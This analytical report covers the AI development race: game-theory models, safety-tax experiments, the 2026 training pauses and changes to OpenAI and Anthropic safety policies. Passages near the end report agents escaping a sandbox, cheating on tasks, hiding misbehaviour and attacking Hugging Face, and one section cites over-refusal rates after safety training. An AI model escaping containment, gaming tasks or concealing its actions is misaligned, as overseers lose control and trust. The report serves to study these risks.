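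When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers race even though they would all be better off playing safe, so regulation helps. Below 33%, racing benefits them and regulation only slows them down. Above 78%, they play safe without regulation. If the prize is far away, the earnings from each step matter more and developers usually play safe without regulation, although in some of those cases the group would gain from taking more risks.

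A 33% risk of disaster can be worth taking here because welfare is measured as the developers' average earnings, and the worst that can happen is the loss of those earnings. The results hold when a disaster also hits other developers, but they leave out harm to anyone outside the race. If the public could be seriously harmed, regulation would be worthwhile at much lower risks. The 33% figure is less useful than the broader finding that a rule can be unnecessary, helpful or harmful depending on how close the prize is and how much speed developers gain by skipping precautions.

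Models also differ on what a laggard will do. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. They contrast this with highly adversarial states, which fits the finding by Roussel and colleagues that a bigger winner's advantage encourages racing. But a weak laggard, which holds back in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, is especially likely to race in Roussel and colleagues' model. A laboratory game, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), supports the second, more worrying prediction, at least for the volunteers who played it.

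There is more agreement that splitting an industry into more companies is risky. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, when the same resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes into speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though the AI they are building has a negative expected value. Mergers can therefore make the public better off in some cases, which poses a problem for competition authorities.

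### What rivals can see of each other

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. Later work is more favorable to openness. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, cite Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's 2024 model of how incomplete knowledge of rivals' capabilities affects spending on safety. In that model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety spending drastically. Overall, the outcome is safer when all states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except where a small lead almost guarantees victory.

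In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

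The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant level of danger that would make an endless race as unattractive as the actual danger does. Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium but lasting mutual pacing is not. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but an endless race is not. Between these cutoffs both are possible, much as in the assurance game.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moved at 0.9 of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms would pace in response to a much smaller danger. Firms can pace without a regulator because each knows that breaking away could start a race.

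Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a delay, it can speed up in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. This is a real concern because the American developers tend to keep finished models in-house. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, could shorten the delay.

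Better monitoring does not always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it is tempted to wait and stop second. Somewhat faster detection can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and the equilibrium returns only when detection becomes very fast. If firms have too little trust that their rivals are rational, they race until disaster strikes.

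These results conflict less than they seem to. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to choose a lower one. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so they can punish cheating. AI developers make many decisions over several years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better for now. It would fit less well when a developer is close to a decisive lead, because there might be no time to respond.

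### Is AI development an arms race?

All of these models assume that developers badly want to reach a prize first. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) questions whether the pressure is as strong as people suppose. She argues that an AI that would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else is about as useful to them as a machine that nobody would bother to build. People all over the world avoid eating sand without a treaty because hardly anyone gains by eating it. Such an AI corresponds to L above 630 in the worked example.

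She also thinks that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid it and it might make them more competitive. Someone in China who edited babies' genes went to prison for it.

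These cases show that economic pressure has limits and that shared norms can sometimes substitute for a treaty. But an edited embryo would take decades to give a country any advantage, whereas AI companies can sell a better model within weeks. The sand comparison also requires developers to agree that the danger is very high, and they don't agree on that.

She suspects that people who worry about AI treat any pressure as unlimited, so that a delay seems worthless unless it lasts forever. A developer can likewise lose a little ground to a rival or a lot, and it might reasonably accept a small loss in return for a large gain in safety.

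### Do developers want everyone to slow down?

There may also be no dilemma if developers prefer racing. Suppose L is 50, so each developer can expect 30 from mutual racing. If taking care delayed the benefits of AI so much that mutual care was worth only 25, both would rather race, and neither would want an agreement.

One participant in an online debate argued that most AI company leaders who take the technology seriously would want a year or two for safety testing if they had no competitors. Under competition, the participant said, each company gains a lot by being slightly ahead and considers only how much risk it adds to what its competitors already create.

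The other replied that developers bear much of the risk themselves, so the best pace for them may be close to the best pace for everyone. He argued that if developers wanted collective restraint, they would be lobbying for slower progress internationally while moving as fast as they could in the meantime, and he knew of no such lobbying.

Developers have since come closer to meeting this test. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed. According to Sinha, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's call for pacing in September, within 48 hours of his making it.

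But Sinha points out that none of those endorsements named a rate of progress, so they committed no one to a specific slowdown. He reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called President Trump and stopped a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the three leading labs. Musk endorsed the September essay only weeks later.

Anthropic comes closest to passing. The waiting period that Amodei wants would bind Anthropic too, and his proposals for China go as far as a full pause. OpenAI partly passes, because its proposed standards could slow developers down, though that isn't their main purpose. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have offered support in principle, which is not lobbying, and SpaceXAI's part in the August calls counts against it. Meta and Nvidia fail on this evidence, although opposing one body doesn't prove they would oppose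 every collective slowdown.

Lobbying for restrictions is an imperfect test of whether a company wants a slowdown. A leading company might lobby for commercial reasons, and one that sincerely wanted a slowdown might decide not to lobby because it expected to fail. It would be better evidence if a company supported a rule that reduced its own lead, and kept supporting it once the rule had a real chance of becoming law.

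## What slowing down costs and what it buys

The models of racing take as given how much a developer loses by being careful. In practice, a careful developer's AI model may perform worse, its work may take longer, and it may lose revenue or fall behind its rivals. The public may also wait longer for any benefits the technology brings.

Who bears the loss from slowing down depends on who slows down. If one developer slows down alone, it may lose a lot, but the public loses little because a rival's model of similar quality is usually only months away. If all developers slow down together, they keep their positions relative to one another, and the public waits longer for better models.

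### Lost performance

In AI safety, a "safety tax" is the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Experiments mostly measure the lost performance, and recent ones focus on reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained an open-weight reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer responses. They tried two kinds of response. DirectRefusal examples contain a short, fixed line of thought and then a refusal, while SafeChain examples reason at length. They then tested the model on maths and science questions and counted how often it gave a harmful answer to 1,000 new harmful prompts.

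| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by seven points. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so almost the only drawback was worse performance.

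But safety training can reduce a model's performance without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Some of the performance loss therefore comes from training that suits the model badly.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger loss in a smaller model. Safety training reduced its average accuracy from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on which of three datasets was used. When the model first rephrased the safety examples in its own words, its accuracy after training was between 42.3% and 48.7%, and its average safety score stayed within about three points of the score from ordinary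 safety training.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), however, report almost no loss of reasoning ability from safety training in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. They also used DirectRefusal, but trained only a small add-on to the model's weights. All three of their models became about as safe as with full training, and their reasoning scores dropped slightly on some tests and improved on others. The researchers did not test the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

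*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that its method effectively eliminates the tax on models of 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The method adjusts each safety update so that it doesn't conflict with reasoning. On five tests of maths, coding and knowledge, the average score rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for the smallest model and from 73.4 to 73.8 for a 14-billion-parameter model, but fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The largest model lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge. These changes are small enough to be mostly noise. One of the tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to that score.

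But safety training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Before the training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused about 5% of harmless prompts that look like harmful ones. Afterwards, a version whose safety scores match the headline results refused 48%. Extra training on harmless prompts brought this down to 22%. A model's ability to answer an ordinary question doesn't help a customer if the model refuses to answer it.

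On this evidence, crude safety training can badly damage a reasoning model, but better methods avoid most of the damage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a slight loss after mitigation. Reasoning training had made Huang and colleagues' model far more harmful, but *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) presents evidence that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can improve reasoning without making a model less safe. Future models may therefore need less corrective safety training.

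These experiments mostly use small open models and treat safety as refusing bad requests. Frontier developers also have to watch what their own models do during training and testing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for this. If OpenAI monitored half of the computing it uses to run models, monitoring would add 10% to the total. The models would be just as capable, but OpenAI would have less computing left for research and customers.

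### Lost time

OpenAI's August pause is the best documented of 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for the company's latest models meant for release.

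Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point, as were many tasks involving Astra, the model it was about to launch. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and safety research got priority in the move to more secure systems.

Anthropic initially said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic too had temporarily paused some advanced training. The table compares the three pauses for which there is more detail.

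| | What stopped | What continued | What the company says it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations | "Great cost and delays" to research |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Product launches, including GPT-6 Astra | A "real competitive cost" |
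| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | Smaller research projects and product launches | A possible loss of revenue and of progress relative to rivals |

Neither company has quantified any of this. The closest figure comes from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who said the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. That figure doesn't show how far behind OpenAI fell.

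Anthropic's delay produced some concrete results. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its own software and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. But the number of repairs doesn't show how many depended on the delay, or how serious the flaws were.

Outsiders can confirm very little about the pauses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) relied on OpenAI's announcement, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw its original November date. The best evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, in which it told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement there could get Anthropic into legal trouble, so even the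 hostile Tech Trenches blogger believes that something in the schedule changed.

Anthropic's six-week delay is about half the usual gap between American rivals. At the recent rate of progress, scores on Epoch AI's index rise by roughly 1.6 points in that time. American developers lead China by roughly 28 weeks. One such delay would leave most of that lead, but four would use up 24 weeks of it unless the lead grew in the meantime.

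Each week of delay may also give up more progress than it used to. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, worked inside Anthropic from August to October. Tech Trenches reports METR's estimate that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At double speed, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a three-month delay used to. But delaying pretraining doesn't stop Anthropic from improving the models it already has, and post-training now uses much more computing power.

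Some of the delay will recur with each new model. Altman says that OpenAI now writes a "safety case" before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he accepts that such measures slow progress and argues that they are well worth it.

### Lost revenue and position

The clearest case of a developer giving up some of its lead is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The four-month delay was almost three times as long as the current one. Yet an Anthropic model topped the Artificial Analysis index in late November, so the company either regained its lead or never lost all of it.

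Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but he doesn't say how much revenue.

A delay in pretraining affects sales only from the date the model would have gone on the market. If a new model would add $10 billion a year to a company's revenue, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.2 billion in revenue. The company would lose more if customers moved to a rival in the meantime and stayed there.

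Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning that the delay made headlines, but this is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

Both companies have also protected their current sales. Anthropic released two models on 9 November, while it was postponing pretraining. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. The commercial cost of slowing has probably been modest so far, partly because the companies delayed research and training more than products.

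### Benefits that arrive later

The public would also lose something if the whole field slowed down. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI eventually prevented 1% of those deaths, getting it six weeks later would mean about 70,000 more deaths. Nobody knows whether 1% is realistic, so economists and philosophers have tried to work out how large the benefits must be to justify a given risk.

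In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models a society that chooses how many years to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a fraction g but has a probability δ of killing everyone. A year of life is worth v years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as g is greater than δ × v, so the society should stop when v reaches g/δ.

With g at 10% and δ at 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. Jones starts with v at 6, which means that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life matters more, so v rises. How long they should use AI depends on how quickly this happens:

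- If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, v reaches 10 after 40 years. By then consumption has grown 55-fold, and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%.
- If the value of extra consumption falls off faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), v reaches 10 after about four and a half years, with an accumulated risk of 4%.
- If δ is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all, because g/δ is only 5.

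Jones also finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI would lengthen their lives. A longer life makes up for a risk of death directly, whereas extra consumption matters less and less to people who are already rich.

The basic model supports caution when the yearly risk is high or extra wealth adds little to people's lives. However, the risk in the model never falls, so society can only use AI or stop. The model therefore leaves out the purpose of pacing, which is to give safety research time to make AI less dangerous.

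Nick Bostrom does include safety progress in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only the interests of people already alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If people have 40 years left on average, but a safe superintelligence could give them 1,400 by ending ageing, building it is better than never building it unless the chance of catastrophe is above 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

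That comparison is with never building it, which hardly anyone in the industry proposes. A similar, simplified calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose 1% of people die each year, everyone who lives to see safe superintelligence gains enormously, and launching it now would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. A year's delay would deprive 1% of people of an 80% chance of that gain. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

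If two years of safety work cut the risk from 20% to 10%, about 88% of people could expect to benefit, compared with 80% if developers launched at once. But if each year of work cut the risk by only half a percentage point, waiting would do more harm than good. A six-week delay would need to cut the risk by only about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile.

Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to move quickly until superintelligence is within reach, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Delay looks better if future generations also count, since extinction would prevent their lives while slower medical progress would not. It looks worse to someone old or ill who cares mainly about people alive today.

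McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, adds that a delay would leave people exposed for longer to other threats to their survival, such as engineered diseases, that a safe superintelligence might reduce. He concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if AI is the larger danger and raise it if the other threats are larger.

### Whether delay buys safety

All of these calculations depend on how much safer AI becomes during a delay. In his September essay, as quoted by The Indian Express, Amodei claimed that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers used the time to advance alignment. He would use the time for more careful operations, more testing, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models. He did not estimate how far the risk would fall.

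Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes the underlying case for slowing down in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that safety research takes time, and that developers may lose control if they don't have enough time for it before they build the next generation of AI. He thinks opponents of restraint who accept that such cases are realistic can only answer that in those cases "our plan is to die".

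One objection to slowing down is that useful safety work needs the newest models. Researchers can't study a failure that no existing model shows, and a technique that works on today's models may not work on later ones. Brockman told Business Today that developers may become less able to monitor models by reading their reasoning, as the models do more of it without writing it down. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, so holding back better models could also slow down the defenders.

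Amodei answers that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". The experiments on the safety tax partly support him, since researchers found both the problem and partial remedies using models well behind the frontier. But learning to make a small model refuse harmful requests is far from showing that a superintelligence will obey people.

Carlsmith suggests a compromise between these views. He expects AI to help a great deal with alignment research because human researchers are scarce and slow, but points out that AI systems doing this research would need time too. If AI made safety research five times as productive, for instance, a one-year delay after that point would allow the same amount of safety research as a five-year delay before it. This favours a late pause over an early one, provided that the models are safe enough to do the research and that developers recognise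 when that point has arrived.

Another objection is that factories keep making chips during a pause, and developers could put them all to use when it ends. McAleese lists this "hardware overhang" among the things that could make AI more dangerous, and Carlsmith worries that society would struggle to adapt to a sudden release of built-up progress.

The longer the pause, the larger the overhang. If the computing power available for training doubled every six months, the first run after a six-week pause could be about 17% larger than the last one before it. After a one-year pause it could be four times as large, and after two years 16 times. Overhang is therefore a weak objection to Anthropic's delay but a serious one to a halt lasting a year or two. Developers could reduce the danger by resuming training in steps and testing at each one. A slowdown creates a smaller overhang than a halt because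 developers keep using new chips as they arrive.

The hardest objection to answer is that less careful developers would catch up. As Carlsmith puts it, a developer that uses its lead to work on safety has only as much time as that lead gives it. Amodei's year or two is two to four times as long as the American lead over China. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could no longer build on American work, which is just enough for the one-year figure.

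Amodei agrees that American companies shouldn't slow down alone while Chinese companies are free to advance. He wants tighter chip controls to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. He thinks this would make it easier to negotiate limits with China later. But he warned in September that misaligned AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months. If both forecasts are right, the danger will come well before the United States has widened its lead.

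Carlsmith shares the worry about giving ground to authoritarian governments. He adds that international restraint could concentrate control of AI in too few hands, and that a clumsy attempt could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Even so, he thinks governments and developers should now create the means to slow down, for use if evidence of danger grows. He accepts that the practical ways of slowing down might prove so harmful that continuing would be better, even with a significant risk of losing control of AI.

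## Whether competition lowers safety

The race models assume that developers will trade safety for speed. Whether greater competitive pressure makes real companies take fewer precautions is an empirical question. Precautions include tests, safeguards, delays and binding promises to use them.

Competition lowers safety if a developer takes fewer precautions than it would if its rivals were further behind, even if it takes more than it did last year. Suppose a company tested its models for five weeks last year, tests for six weeks this year and would test for ten if it had no close rival. Its testing has improved, but competition has still shortened its testing by four weeks. Nobody can observe the ten-week figure, so most of the evidence is indirect.

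A bad safety record doesn't establish that competition lowers safety, because bad records have other causes. Alignment is hard, staff make mistakes, and even a company without rivals would like to save money and start selling sooner. In September 2026, for example, a watchdog called the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. This may have broken state law, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). If the allegation is right, staff might have run out of time because of a rival's launch, but they might also have read the law differently or overlooked the requirement.

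Independent ratings of developers' safety practices also lack a comparison with a company free of competitive pressure, because every frontier developer has close rivals.

Some insiders blame the race. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support. Insiders see decisions that outsiders don't, but their judgements about a company's motives are hard for outsiders to check. Written policies are easier to check, and two of them state how a developer's precautions depend on its rivals.

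### Promises that depend on rivals

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a commitment to pause. The company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. It now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

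For some dangers, Anthropic's own plans are close to what it recommends for the industry, and it expects to meet both. The gap is wider for AI that could help moderately resourced groups with expert backing make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. For this danger, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of its models. It recommends that the industry have safeguards strong enough that even well-staffed attackers are unlikely to get past them reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. That would probably require security at about the fourth level of a scale developed by the research institute RAND.

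An appendix describes when Anthropic will still take its competitors into account. It does not cover the case in the last row of the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
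| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The two commitments to delay cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic promises to wait when it would lose little ground by doing so, but makes no such promise for the case that matters most in a race, when a less careful rival is close behind.

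Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards that the old policy would have required for later models. RAND, for instance, describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

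A company without rivals would have faced the same ambiguous tests and impossible standards, but it could have responded by waiting. Anthropic argues that in a competitive market, waiting could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Firstpost quotes a company statement that also cites "heightened competition". The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thinks this explanation is oversimplified but doesn't seem wrong.

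This is good evidence that competition weakened a promise, but weaker evidence that it reduced the precautions Anthropic actually takes. The company said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It also promised to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Still, the old promise was itself a precaution, because it was meant to hold when Anthropic would be most tempted to go ahead.

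OpenAI changed its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Under the earlier version, it would not release a model above "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The new version has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may release a model that reaches High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development.

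The new version also has a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and three conditions apply:

- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it;
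- OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the danger once a rival's unprotected model is available. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from the rival's model, OpenAI's model prevents little by refusing. This argument is reasonable for a single danger at a single moment, but it causes problems when several developers follow it. On a scale of 0 to 100, OpenAI's safeguards might score 80, another developer's 70 and a newcomer's 40. If the two careful companies both had this clause, each could drop to 41 and still be more protective than the newcomer. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and each company would judge for itself whether it had met that condition.

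Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among those who criticised the clause. Because OpenAI must publicly acknowledge using it, outsiders should at least learn if it does. But under the framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also weighs the baseline risk from models that other companies have already released when it reviews the safeguards for a planned release. A rival's carelessness could therefore affect an ordinary release decision without any announcement.

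These terms may not last. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also announced stricter measures, with safeguards starting earlier in development.

### Shorter tests

According to The Decoder, press reports in spring 2025 claimed that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke replied that the company had struck a good balance.

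The reviews became shorter, as the claim about competition would predict, but OpenAI had also changed how it tests its models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI built automated tests to keep up, and said that experts would still carry out slower "deep dives". An automated test can be much quicker than a human one without being worse, so the length of a review is a poor measure of its quality. Better evidence would be whether the deep dives had become shorter, or whether users later found problems that a longer review would have caught.

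If competition pushes developers to release models more often, safety tests that can't be sped up become less useful, even if developers still run all of them. For example, Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' knowledge of biology was. The results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

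Competition can change a company's priorities quickly. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* describes how Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT at the expense of other projects. The delayed projects it names are advertising and a personal assistant, so the episode shows commercial pressure but not a cut in safety work.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. Martin says the agents organised themselves to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid their misbehaviour.

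OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with new monitoring in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That would have given the security team more than 30 hours to step in before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The replay probably overstates how well the system would work in a real attack, because OpenAI already knew what this one looked like.

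Haste could explain why OpenAI didn't have this monitoring in July, since the monitoring uses a lot of extra computing power and a company in a close race has a reason to put off that expense. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, suggests that the company instead trusted sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) too much. One lesson in the paper is that developers can't rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. A company with no rivals could have made the same mistake.

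Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Two competitors could fail in similar ways because both were under pressure to hurry or because neither understood the risk. Haste is a plausible but unproven explanation. It would be much more convincing if records showed that someone at OpenAI had asked for better monitoring before July and a manager had refused in order to protect the schedule.

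### Competition among structural biologists

Evidence from AI companies is hard to interpret because much else changes along with competition. *Race to the Bottom*, a study by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, looks at structural biology, where the effects of competition are easier to isolate. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The team that publishes a structure first gets much of the credit.

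Hill and Stein used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how much attention its structure would attract. The more promising projects drew more competition. Teams finished them faster and produced structures of lower quality by the field's objective measures.

The structures of important proteins might be worse because those proteins are harder to work on. To test this, Hill and Stein looked separately at research consortia that aimed to map large numbers of proteins and had less to gain from being first. Among these groups, the link between a promising project and a poor structure was much weaker. This suggests that the race for credit caused much of the loss of quality.

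The study is a good reason to expect some effect in AI, since an AI team that fears losing a prize also has a reason to stop checking sooner. But it can't show how large that effect is, because AI differs from biology in ways that could make it smaller or larger. It could be smaller because an unsafe AI model can lead to lost customers, lawsuits or worse for its maker, while a biologist who publishes a poor structure suffers little and another team can improve on it later. It could be larger because AI developers can take shortcuts that no outsider will notice, while biologists have agreed measures of quality that anyone can apply to a published structure.

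### Caution despite close rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 while close rivals carried on. When Altman announced OpenAI's summer pause, he said the whole field would have to coordinate on shared standards but that OpenAI would act on its own in the meantime. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site. OpenAI also held back a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

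These decisions refute the strong version of the claim, that a developer in a close race can't exercise any restraint. Competition may still reduce restraint, because the same companies might have paused earlier or for longer if the race had been less close.

The pauses also interrupted less work than the word "pause" suggests. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* cites OpenAI's own chart of the summer restrictions and concludes that the company's computing power "moved rather than stopped". OpenAI also had selfish reasons to act, since it had just lost control of its own agents. Anthropic's delay to its next training run is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. However, Anthropic had the top-ranked model at about that time, and a leading company is under less competitive pressure.

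OpenAI's monitoring improved, whatever the company's motives. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service. The new monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Amodei argues that competition can even raise safety standards, in a "race to the top", because recruits and customers prefer careful companies. The safety practices that rivals have publicly copied are a better test of this claim than his own account of recruitment.

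Anthropic's main example is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Within a few months of its publication in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. Some companies have also added filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. The timing supports the idea that rivals followed Anthropic's example, although all three companies were worried about the same dangers and the other two might have written such policies anyway.

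The frameworks' survival is weaker evidence, because governments now require them. OpenAI publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules.

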